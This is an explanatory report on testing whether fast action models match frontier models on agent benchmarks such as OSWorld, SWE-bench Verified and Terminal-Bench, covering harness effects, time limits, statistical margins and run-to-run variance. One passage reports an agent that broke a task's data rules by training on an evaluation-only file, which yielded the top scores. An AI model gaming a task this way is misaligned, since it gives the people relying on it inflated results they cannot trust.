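# How to tell whether a fast action model matches a slower frontier model on agent benchmarks

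## What it means for a fast model to match a frontier model

An AI agent is a language model that operates software. It reads the state of a screen or terminal, chooses a click, command or edit, sees the result and chooses again. A long task can take several hundred of these steps, and the user waits and pays for each one, so developers have good reason to make them faster or cheaper. A *fast action model* is a model built or served for that purpose. Its maker usually compares it with a *reference model*, a slower or more expensive model at the frontier of ability, and says that the two match.

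The evidence is nearly always a score on an *agent benchmark*, a set of tasks in which a model acts over many steps in a software environment and is scored on the result. The Decoder, in *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, applied the word "matches" to a single coding model with a much lower price per token (a word or a piece of one). Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, adapted the instructions to each model on a banking benchmark. In one configuration, the cheaper option was a system that sent difficult situations to a larger model. The costs leave out the developer's time.

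### Ways to make a fast action model

The most direct way to build a fast action model is to train a small model for one kind of work. *Fara1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues) presents a family of Microsoft models that do little besides operate a web browser. *Holo3.1* (2026) presents another family of computer-use models, with versions that run entirely on the user's own device. A small model needs less computation for each token, and special hardware can multiply the speed gain. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports that this smaller coding model produces over 1,000 tokens per second.

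Other developers take an open model, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, and train it further. Cursor, which makes a code editor, did this for its Composer models. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes more pretraining to improve the model's knowledge of code, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely. Cursor states that it started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

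Users can also make a model faster by lowering its reasoning effort, which leaves its weights unchanged. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max. Lower levels produce less thinking and fewer, terser tool calls, with some loss of capability. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that the setting also governs how many files the model reads and how much it checks its own work. For testing purposes, the same weights at two effort levels are therefore two different models. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default, while earlier Opus models run at high, so a claim that a fast model matches Opus is incomplete unless it states the effort level Opus ran at.

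Finally, a company can serve unchanged weights on faster hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times its standard speed on Cerebras chips. Cerebras (2026) states that the weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings are the same as on the standard service. Whole tasks sped up less than token output did, by 5.6 times on one sample of professional work. Anthropic's *Fast mode* also offers an unchanged model at up to 2.5 times the output speed, but at a higher price.

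If the two services run identical weights with identical settings, they should score the same, and a test is mainly a check for serving faults. If the fast model is small, retrained or run at low effort, equal scores can't be assumed, and only test results can show whether it matches the frontier model.

### One task, from instruction to score

OSWorld is a computer-use benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark task by task, describes one small job in which a spreadsheet is open at 260% zoom on a Linux machine. The agent receives a complaint that the cells are too big to click on and a request to "zoom out a little bit".

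The model acts on the machine through the *harness*, the program that gives the model its tools, prompts, memory and limits. The harness sends the instruction with an observation, typically a screenshot. The model replies with an action, in this case a line of Python that moves the mouse to the zoom bar and clicks. The harness executes it and sends back a new screenshot. The loop runs until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches the step limit. A separate program, the checker, then inspects only the final state of the machine. For this task it tests only whether the zoom level has fallen. Epoch AI found that a click on the right spot of the bar could shrink the sheet to an unreadable 10%, and the checker would pass that too.

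The score depends on several things besides the model, including the harness. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a successor with much longer tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks when the harness allowed one tool call per step and 18.2% when it allowed several, though with so few tasks, chance could produce a gap of that size. Epoch AI notes that the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench reports scores for combinations of model and agent program, because the program can make a large difference.

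The step limit matters at least as much. In XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0% depending on its step budget. The same step limit can also allow different numbers of actions. In the *OSWORLD 2.0* runs, Opus 4.7 made about 597 tool calls in 161 steps when it could batch them, and 318 calls in 318 steps when it could not. A step limit therefore favours models that batch their actions, while a time limit favours fast models.

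Some checkers accept wrong results, as the zoom checker does, and others reject correct ones. In another OSWorld task, the model has to search for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires a time of noon on both days, which the instruction never mentions. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks contain serious errors. These errors may not cancel out when two models are compared on the same tasks, because one model may tend to choose noon when the other doesn't.

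A pass-or-fail score works for a short task such as setting a zoom level, but it is crude for a task that takes an afternoon. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace orders through email and a bank's website, react to a message that arrives midway and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting. The benchmark therefore checks an average of 27 checkpoints per task and reports two scores. The *binary score* is the share of tasks that the agent completed in full. The *partial score* is the average share of checkpoints that it met per task.

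### The kinds of suite

Most claims of a match use three kinds of benchmark suite. In computer-use suites, the agent works through a screen or a browser. In coding suites, such as Terminal-Bench, it edits and runs programs. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task as consisting of a written instruction, a container (a sealed software environment), tests that verify the result, and a reference solution that proves the task is possible. In tool-calling suites, the agent gets a list of functions, such as one that looks up an order and one that refunds it, and has to call the right ones with the right arguments.

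| Suite | Kind | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | computer use | 369, or 361 without the eight that need Google Drive |
| OSWorld 2.0 | computer use | 108 |
| Online-Mind2Web | computer use, on live websites | 300 |
| SWE-bench Verified | coding | 500 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | coding | 89 |

Tool-calling suites have no row because their task count changes with the version and with the subject areas that a tester selects.

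Many results on these suites are *self-reported scores*, which the model's maker measured and published. Sometimes the maker also wrote the suite, as Cursor did with CursorBench.

### Four things "matches" can mean

A *run* is one attempt by a model at every task in a suite. The share of tasks it solves estimates *pass@1*, the probability that a single attempt solves a task, averaged over the tasks. When people say that a fast model matches a frontier model, they most often mean that the two have about the same average score.

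A developer could report a match or a clear loss from the same runs, depending on which score it used. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, with batched actions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are almost level on the partial score, at 49.5% and 48.9%, but their binary scores are 13.0% and 18.2%.

A more careful claim is that the fast model is at most a stated *margin* worse than the reference, where the margin is the largest shortfall that would still count as a match. Of the four meanings, only this one includes a threshold for passing.

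Somebody who swaps one model for another in a working product may need the new model to succeed on the same tasks as the old one, which equal average scores don't guarantee. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and versions compressed to save memory. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. Those were mostly question-answering tests. With agents, results can also vary between runs of the same model on the same task. If a model had a 60% chance of success on every task, two of its runs would disagree on an average of 48% of tasks (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Disagreement between a fast model and a reference model is therefore only meaningful when compared with the disagreement between runs of the same model.

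Two further measures distinguish steady from erratic success. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a task, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k do. Suppose one model always solves the same 60% of tasks and no others, while another has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 60%. Over three attempts, the steady model's pass@3 and pass^3 are still 60%, while the erratic model's are about 94% and 22%. A user who can check results and retry would therefore prefer the erratic model, but one who needs the same job done correctly every night would not.

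The last meaning is equal value once time and cost are counted, which is possible even when the models differ in ability. A model that costs less per attempt can still cost more per completed task. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 cost about $25.50 per attempted task and Opus 4.7 about $33.60. Dividing by the share of tasks each completed gives about $196 per completed task for GPT-5.5 and $185 for Opus. Hallie makes a similar point about hard coding work, where a smaller model may lose its price advantage through extra iterations, though the article's cost curves are illustrations, not measurements. Failures also add to the cost if a person has to find and repair them.

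### How much of a score is chance

Suppose a model solves a share p of n tasks in one run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of that rate, which is the typical distance between the measured value and the true one:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For two models that two testers measured independently, the standard error of the difference between their rates is

SE(difference) = √( SE(fast)² + SE(reference)² )

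A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

In an invented example, a fast model solves 60 of 100 tasks and the reference model solves 64. The standard errors of the two scores are 4.9 and 4.8 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference is 6.9. The fast model is 4 points behind, with a 95% interval from about 17 points behind to 9 points ahead.

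Real benchmarks often have the same problem. For a model that solves 60% of tasks in a single run, the standard error is 2.2 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 5.2 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. On Terminal-Bench, a 14-point gap between two such models would not be significant in an ordinary test. The formula also applies to the binary scores from *OSWORLD 2.0*, where the 5.2-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 has a standard error of 4.9, so one run per model does not establish that Opus finishes more tasks.

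These figures are calculated as if the two models' results were unrelated, which overstates the uncertainty when both attempt the same tasks. A *paired comparison* uses the difference between the models' scores on each task. Miller shows that if the same tasks tend to be hard for both models, much of the variation cancels and the interval narrows. In the invented example, if the models' results differ on only 16 tasks, with the fast model alone solving 6 and the reference alone solving 10, the standard error drops from 6.9 points to 4.0.

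### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two models are equally good and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. The 60 and 64 above don't differ enough to reject it, but they are also compatible with a fast model that is 17 points worse. Failing to reject equality therefore doesn't show that the models match, because the test may have been too weak to detect a difference.

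Treating a nonsignificant difference as a match also gives developers who want to claim one an incentive to test on fewer tasks, because small samples make real gaps harder to detect. If a fast model solved 10 of 20 tasks and the reference model solved 14, the 20-point gap would not be statistically significant under the standard-error formula. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), a comparison of AI agents with human experts at reverse engineering, states, "A difference test cannot show that two groups are the same."

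A *non-inferiority test* corrects this by starting from the assumption that the fast model is worse than the reference by at least the margin. The fast model counts as a match only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. With the usual 5% threshold, a fast model that really was worse by the full margin would pass at most about one time in twenty. A model passes only if the whole plausible range for the difference lies above the permitted shortfall, so a small suite, which widens the range, makes a match harder to claim. With a margin of 5 points, the invented model fails because its range extends to 17 points behind. The result is inconclusive, not proof that the model is inferior, and resolving it takes more data.

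An equivalence test also requires that the fast model not be better than the reference by more than the margin. Few buyers would object to a fast model that beat the reference, so the one-sided test suits this question. In a large experiment, a difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models inside different harnesses and found that one harness had a statistically significant effect that was within the study's 2-point margin, and therefore too small to matter by its own standard.

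The result then depends on the margin, which statistics cannot determine. *Safety Under Scaffolding* chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy, but cautions that 2 points mean something different at a baseline of 98%, where a 2-point drop doubles the failures, than at 70%. The tester also has to fix the margin before seeing results, since almost any pair of models will match at some margin. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a margin of 5 points in advance, and its cheaper set-up proved equivalent to GPT-5.2. The set-up was equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6 only at 7 points, so the paper reports "near-parity" rather than a match. In the neighbouring field of model compression, Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had stated a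 numerical margin beforehand.

### This suite, or tasks of this kind

Matching a frontier model on OSWorld is a narrower claim than matching it at operating a computer, and the two claims have different uncertainties. The OSWorld claim covers a fixed list of tasks, so its only statistical uncertainty comes from *run-to-run variance*, which is how much the score changes when the same model repeats the same tasks under the same settings. Enough repeated runs can make that uncertainty as small as needed.

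The broader claim is also subject to *task-sampling error*, the uncertainty that comes from testing on these tasks and not on others of the same kind. Miller treats the tasks in a suite as a random draw from an imaginary, unlimited population of similar ones. The formula for a single run includes both this error and the randomness of the run itself. The share of each depends on the model. In one of Miller's examples, where the model's chance of solving each task is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two thirds of the variance comes from the run and one third from the choice of tasks. On a suite of 108 tasks, that gives a standard error of 4.8 points after one run. Repeating the same tasks indefinitely would reduce it to 2.8 points, and reducing it further would require more tasks.

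Even this calculation makes the broader claim look stronger than it is, because benchmark tasks are not drawn at random. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*. The formula applies to more tasks written by the same people in the same way, and a buyer's own work may be quite different.

The tasks in a benchmark can change over time. XLANG Lab revised most OSWorld instructions and checkers in July 2025, and by the time of Epoch AI's review it had changed about another 10% of the instructions. Roughly a tenth of the tasks also rely on live web data. A new score for the fast model and an older published score for the reference model can therefore come from different versions of the benchmark.

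## Repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified: how far a score moves by chance

Most published agent scores come from a single run, so readers can't tell how much the score would change on a second run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to resolve a reported issue in a real software project and automated tests check the result.

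The researchers tested three open models. Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model after further training for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two harnesses. Nano-agent is a minimal one that the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym is a richer one that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. A model's *temperature* setting controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. The researchers tested each pairing of model and harness at the temperature that the model's makers recommend and at 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token. Ten runs of each of these twelve configurations on 500 tasks made 60,000 attempts.

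The table gives the average score over ten runs and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation between runs, both in percentage points.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
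| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, for example, scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. A developer who happened to publish the lowest score for an old version and the highest for a new one would report a 3.6-point gain without having changed anything. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same configuration should differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time.

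None of these models solved more than about 64% of the tasks, and a stronger model's score can vary less between runs. If the results on different tasks vary independently, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed the binomial standard error, √( p(1 − p) / n ). For a model that solves 90% of 500 tasks (p = 0.9, n = 500), the maximum is 1.3 percentage points.

Changing the harness moved some scores much more than chance did. On R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 are half a point apart at their recommended temperatures, so someone who tested only there would conclude that they match. On nano-agent, Devstral-2 leads by 32 points. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason, which could be that DeepSWE-preview was trained in R2E-Gym or that R2E-Gym allowed only 100 tool calls per attempt, compared with 500 on nano-agent.

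### Why temperature 0 does not make runs repeatable

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make results more repeatable in this experiment. The standard deviation between runs fell in none of the six pairings and rose in four, though with ten runs each those increases could be chance.

Repeated runs can differ partly because of rounding. To choose a token, a server adds up a very large number of products and rounds as it goes, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, how the server divides the work, and how many other requests it is processing at that moment. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can determine which one ranks higher. The software environment can also add variation, for instance when a tool takes longer to respond in one attempt than in another.

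One different token is enough to make two attempts diverge, because each token the model chooses depends on everything it has written so far. Bjarnason and colleagues measured where pairs of attempts first differed. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median was the 5th token at the recommended temperature, about 0.5% of the way through the attempt. At temperature 0 it was the 56th token, still very early in an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens.

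In one pair of attempts, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites. At temperature 0, the first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical in both attempts. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and passed. Bjarnason and colleagues expect scores to vary more on longer tasks because such small differences compound, but they did not test longer tasks.

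Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how well a model performs. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points on nano-agent and 15 on R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's score hardly changed. A tester who set both models to 0 to make the comparison repeatable would put DeepSWE-preview at a disadvantage and still have to repeat the runs.

### How many runs a small difference needs

The usual remedy is to run each model several times and compare the averages. The number of runs depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard formula for comparing two averages:

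n ≥ 2 × ( (z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ )²

Here n is the number of runs of each model, σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the models. With z₁ = 1.96, two equally good models will appear to differ 5% of the time, and with z₂ = 0.84, the test will detect a true difference of size Δ 80% of the time. For a 2-point difference and the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the formula gives 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² = 8.8, so each model needs nine runs.

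Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed, so a 1-point difference takes 36 runs of each model. The number also depends heavily on σ, which a tester seldom knows in advance. Detecting a 1-point difference would take 8 runs of each model at the lowest standard deviation in the experiment, 0.7 points, and 51 at the highest, 1.8 points. A 5-point difference takes only two runs of each model at the median standard deviation.

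These counts apply to detecting a difference on the same 500 tasks. Showing that two models match within a margin requires a separate calculation, which is in the worked comparison near the end of the report.

### Steady and erratic success

Repeated runs also show whether a model succeeds on the same tasks each time. Suppose a model attempts each task m times and solves a given task in c of those attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate pass@k and pass^k as follows:

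pass@k = average over all tasks of [ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) ]

pass^k = average over all tasks of [ C(c, k) / C(m, k) ]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The first formula subtracts from 1 the share of all possible sets of k attempts, drawn from the m available, in which every attempt failed. The second gives the share in which every attempt succeeded. When k = 1, both reduce to c / m, the ordinary success rate.

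Ten attempts at a task can be grouped into 252 different sets of five. If the model succeeded in eight of the ten, every set includes at least one success because only two attempts failed, so the task's pass@5 is 100%. All five attempts succeeded in 56 of the sets, so its pass^5 is 22%. If the model succeeded in only three of the ten, the task's pass@5 is 92% and its pass^5 is zero.

Over all 500 tasks, DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. So in a typical set of five attempts, it solved 15.5% of the tasks every time, failed 47.1% every time, and had mixed results on the other 37.4%, about 187 tasks. If it had solved the same tasks in every run, all three figures would have been 34.4%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%.

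Devstral-2 on nano-agent was steadier. Its pass@1 was 63.5%. It solved 76.2% of the tasks in at least one of five runs (pass@5) and 49.1% in all five (pass^5), so its results were mixed on about 27% of the tasks. Someone who saw only the pass@1 score might not guess that the model solved fewer than half of the tasks every time.

In the R2E-Gym results, two configurations have nearly the same pass@1 but different reliability. Devstral-2 at temperature 0 averaged 35.4%, one point more than DeepSWE-preview at its recommended temperature, a difference that chance could explain with ten runs each. But Devstral-2's pass@5 was about 60%, compared with 52.9% for DeepSWE-preview. Devstral-2 spread a similar number of successes over more tasks, so it was less reliable on the tasks it could solve. A team that can retry until a solution passes good automatic checks would get more from Devstral-2 here,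 despite the similar averages.

### What repetition cannot reduce

Averaging ten runs gives a quite precise estimate of a model's score on the 500 tasks. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 point, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.3 points. That precision doesn't apply to new tasks. According to *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, the binomial standard error overstates the uncertainty about performance on the benchmark's own questions but is valid for performance on the wider population of similar questions.

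Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes the relation between the two uncertainties as a sum:

total variance = run-to-run variance + task-sampling variance

The ten-run results allow a rough check. At 31.4% on 500 tasks, the binomial standard error is √(0.314 × 0.686 / 500), or about 2.1 points. That covers both kinds of uncertainty for a single run. Variances add and standard deviations don't, so the figures have to be squared first:

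- total variance: 2.08² = 4.3
- run-to-run variance: 1.0² = 1.0
- task-sampling variance: 4.3 − 1.0 = 3.3, which is a standard error of 1.8 points

Averaging ten runs divides the run-to-run variance by ten but leaves the rest of the variance unchanged, so the standard error for new tasks of the same kind falls only from 2.1 points to just over 1.8.

The split is uncertain because ten runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The true value behind the 1.0 could plausibly be between 0.7 and 1.8. If it were 1.5 points, the experiment's median, run-to-run variance would make up about half of the total instead of a quarter. Wang points out that an estimate based on the spread of a few run averages can be quite inaccurate, and that the results on individual questions give a much better one.

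Repeated runs can easily seem more informative than they are. Ten runs on 500 tasks produce 5,000 results, and using 5,000 as the sample size in the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.7 points. That treats ten attempts at one task as attempts at ten different tasks. The true standard error for new tasks is more than twice as large.

Extra runs do little to improve an estimate of a model's absolute score on new tasks, but they can help a lot when testing whether one model is as good as another on the same tasks. Miller showed that much of the task-sampling variance cancels in such paired comparisons, and Wang finds that run-to-run variance is typically the larger part of what remains. In one SWE-bench Verified example, with two models trained from the same starting point, the task-sampling error of the difference was only about a sixth of the run-to-run error.

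### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting this split as a single number, the *intraclass correlation* (ICC):

ICC = task variance / (task variance + run variance)

Task variance is the variation in a model's success rate from one task to another, and run variance is the variation between attempts at the same task. The ICC is 1 if the model either always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if its chance of success is the same on every task. Based on the rough split above, the ICC for DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent is about 0.77.

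Mustahsan and colleagues give the example of two agents that both score 73%, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. Averaged over tasks, the chance that two attempts at the same task disagree is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ICC), where p is the agent's score. This is 13% for the first agent and 28% for the second.

The ICC also helps testers plan how to use a fixed number of attempts. Spreading them over more tasks gives a better estimate of general ability than repeating a few tasks. If task variance is five times run variance, 100 tasks with 4 attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each. Once testers have used every task in a suite, they can no longer add tasks to reduce the error.

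The ICC can mislead when used to grade a model. Mustahsan and colleagues ran models 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark that tests reasoning and tool use. On the hardest level, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% correctly with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 with web search answered 44.2% correctly with an ICC of 0.63. They conclude that single-run results for GPT-4o are essentially unreliable. By the formula above, however, two attempts by GPT-4o would disagree on about 9% of questions and two by GPT-5 on about 18%. GPT-4o's results repeat more often because it nearly always fails. Its ICC is low because the questions hardly differ in difficulty for it, so the variance between questions is small compared with the variance between runs.

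For the same reason, their advice to trust a gain in accuracy only when the ICC also rises seems too strict. A model can become more accurate and less predictable at once. On FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several documents, GPT-5 with search scored 77% (ICC 0.50) and GPT-4o with search scored 64% (ICC 0.74). A buyer would want to know about both changes, but the lower ICC is not evidence that the higher accuracy is due to chance.

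### Stable totals and unstable tasks

Agents' scores seem to vary much less than these in some later experiments, and much more in others. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on short tasks with single parts of web pages, such as date pickers and sliders. They ran four models twice on the same 278 tasks in each of two interfaces, and the scores from the two runs never differed by more than 1.4 points.

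Results on individual tasks were less stable. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots alone, scored 52.5% in both runs, but 48 tasks (17.3%) changed result, 24 from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. If each change is equally likely to go either way, 48 changes typically leave a net difference of about √48, or 7 tasks (2.5 points), so the identical totals were partly luck.

The same arithmetic gives between-run standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points across the eight combinations of model and interface, the same range that Bjarnason and colleagues observed on SWE-bench Verified. Much of the apparent contrast comes from the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst of ten runs differ by about 4.6 points on average, and two runs by about 1.7. Completion times were less steady than scores. The average time for a successful task changed by up to 11 seconds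 between the two runs, although the number of actions hardly changed, so a claim about speed also needs repeated runs.

On long tasks, a model's score can vary widely between runs of the same task. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 106 office tasks that cross several business applications and usually take more than 100 steps. On a task about an employee's grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned partial scores of 0, 0.21 and 0.68 in three runs. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus earned 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10. The software started from the same state each time. Shi and colleagues attribute the swings to early choices, such as which application to open first, because an agent that spends 50 steps on a bad approach may have too few left to recover.

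They chose these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common large swings are. Across the whole suite, taking the best of three attempts instead of one raised the average score of four models by roughly 8 points, which suggests such swings are not rare. None of the six attempts above completed its task, so the binary score would be zero for all of them and would show no variation.

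A suite's average score can be steady even when its task scores vary widely, because lucky and unlucky results mostly offset each other. For a pass-or-fail task with even odds, the standard deviation of one attempt is 50 points. For the average of 500 such tasks, it is 2.2 points. The swing of 0.68 (68 points) on the grievance task would move the average of all 106 tasks in SaaS-Bench by about 0.6 points.

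That offsetting doesn't help a team that needs an agent for only one task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) examined this case with 584 attempts at a single task, in which an agent tries to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The central experiment ran each of six pairings of a harness and a model 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. In comparisons of two pairings that used the same model, with three attempts each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28 to 44% of the possible draws.

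Picking the highest score made the problem worse, because the seven highest scores all came from attempts in which the agent broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation. The agent broke these rules in 10 of the 312 attempts.

In a separate experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared 156 new attempts by GLM-5.3 with the 156 attempts by the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash from the central experiment. GLM-5.3 Flash averaged 0.7380, and GLM-5.3, at about fifteen times the list price, averaged 0.7471. With some 150 valid attempts for each model, the larger model's lead is seven standard errors, far too large to put down to chance. Yet if each model made only one attempt, the cheaper one would win 28% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka caution that results from one task don't show how the models compare across many, which is what a suite measures.

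## Terminal-Bench: how machines, time limits and faulty tasks change scores

Repeated runs show how much a score varies when the test stays the same. When the maker of a fast model compares its score with one that another company published, the machines, time limits and even tasks may differ, and averaging more runs doesn't remove those differences. The best evidence of how much they affect scores comes from Terminal-Bench, a coding suite that gives each task its own allowance of processors, memory and time.

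### One model under six memory and processor settings

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of machine errors, most of them unrelated to the model. A container has two memory settings, the amount the system reserves for it and the amount at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the figure in the task's specification, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that was going well. The official leaderboard ran on a service that tolerates such spikes.

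Anthropic then ran the suite with one Claude model and one harness under six settings, from strict enforcement of the specified resources to no cap. Machine errors fell at every step, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the specification and 0.5% with no cap. Up to three times the specification, the success rate changed no more than chance could explain (p = 0.40), because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the specification and no cap, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while machine errors fell by only 1.6 points, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The success rate was 6 points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

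The extra gain came from approaches that need a lot of memory. For example, one task is to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some AI models start by installing several large data-science libraries, and under a tight memory limit the installation runs out of memory before they start writing the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which works under both tight and generous limits.

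Anthropic found that a bigger machine raised its own models' scores by different amounts, so the gap between two models can depend on the size of the machine even when both are tested on the same one. It hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. The problem is worse when two testers use different machines. Suppose a maker tests its fast model with no resource cap, gets 60%, and reports a match with a reference model that scored 60% under strict limits. If removing the cap added 6 points to the fast model's score, it would be 6 points behind under the same strict limits, more than a 5-point margin allows.

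Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. The same caution applies to a tie. The effect of the set-up also varies by benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

### What a time limit does to a fast model

Terminal-Bench limits the time for each attempt, whereas many computer-use suites limit the number of steps. Suppose a task allows 15 minutes. The reference model takes 18 seconds to produce each step, the fast model takes 3, and each command then takes 2 seconds to run. In 15 minutes, the reference model can complete 45 steps and the fast model 180. If the task needs 60 steps from either model, the fast one finishes in five minutes and the reference model runs out of time. If the task had a step limit instead of a time limit,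 both models could finish within 100 steps, but neither could within 50.

Slow commands shrink the fast model's advantage. If each command takes 27 seconds, because the agent is compiling programs or training models, the reference model gets 20 steps and the fast model gets 30. The fast model then gets only 1.5 times as many steps, although it writes six times as fast.

A time limit can therefore produce a tie between unequal models. Suppose the reference model would solve 60 of 100 tasks with unlimited time, and the fast model 52. If the limit stops the reference model on eight tasks it would have solved, and never stops the fast model, both score 52%. The models do match for someone who needs an answer within 15 minutes, but someone who can leave the job running overnight would lose 8 points by switching to the fast one.

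*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended at the time limit. The share was 68% in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, though each harness ran different models. An attempt that runs out of time can still pass, because the checker grades whatever state the agent left behind, and 11.8% of the attempts that timed out did pass.

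Small models did not necessarily finish sooner. In Terminus-2, the suite's own basic harness, attempts by GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B ran out of time more often than they ended in a wrong answer. All but Kimi are small models, and GPT-5.4 mini was running at its highest effort level. Vals AI, which tests models independently, lists Nemotron 3.5 Lightning at about one cent and 17 minutes per task, with a score of 10.9%. A low-priced model, or one that generates tokens quickly, can still take a long time to finish a task if it needs many more tokens.

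Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limits to as much as 32 times their original length to separate speed from ability. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. The extra time closed most of the gap for GPT-5.4 and cut the gap for GPT-5.4 mini to 5 points, so most of Codex's advantage was speed. The small Qwen and Gemma models also solved more tasks as the limits grew, but levelled off below the stronger models.

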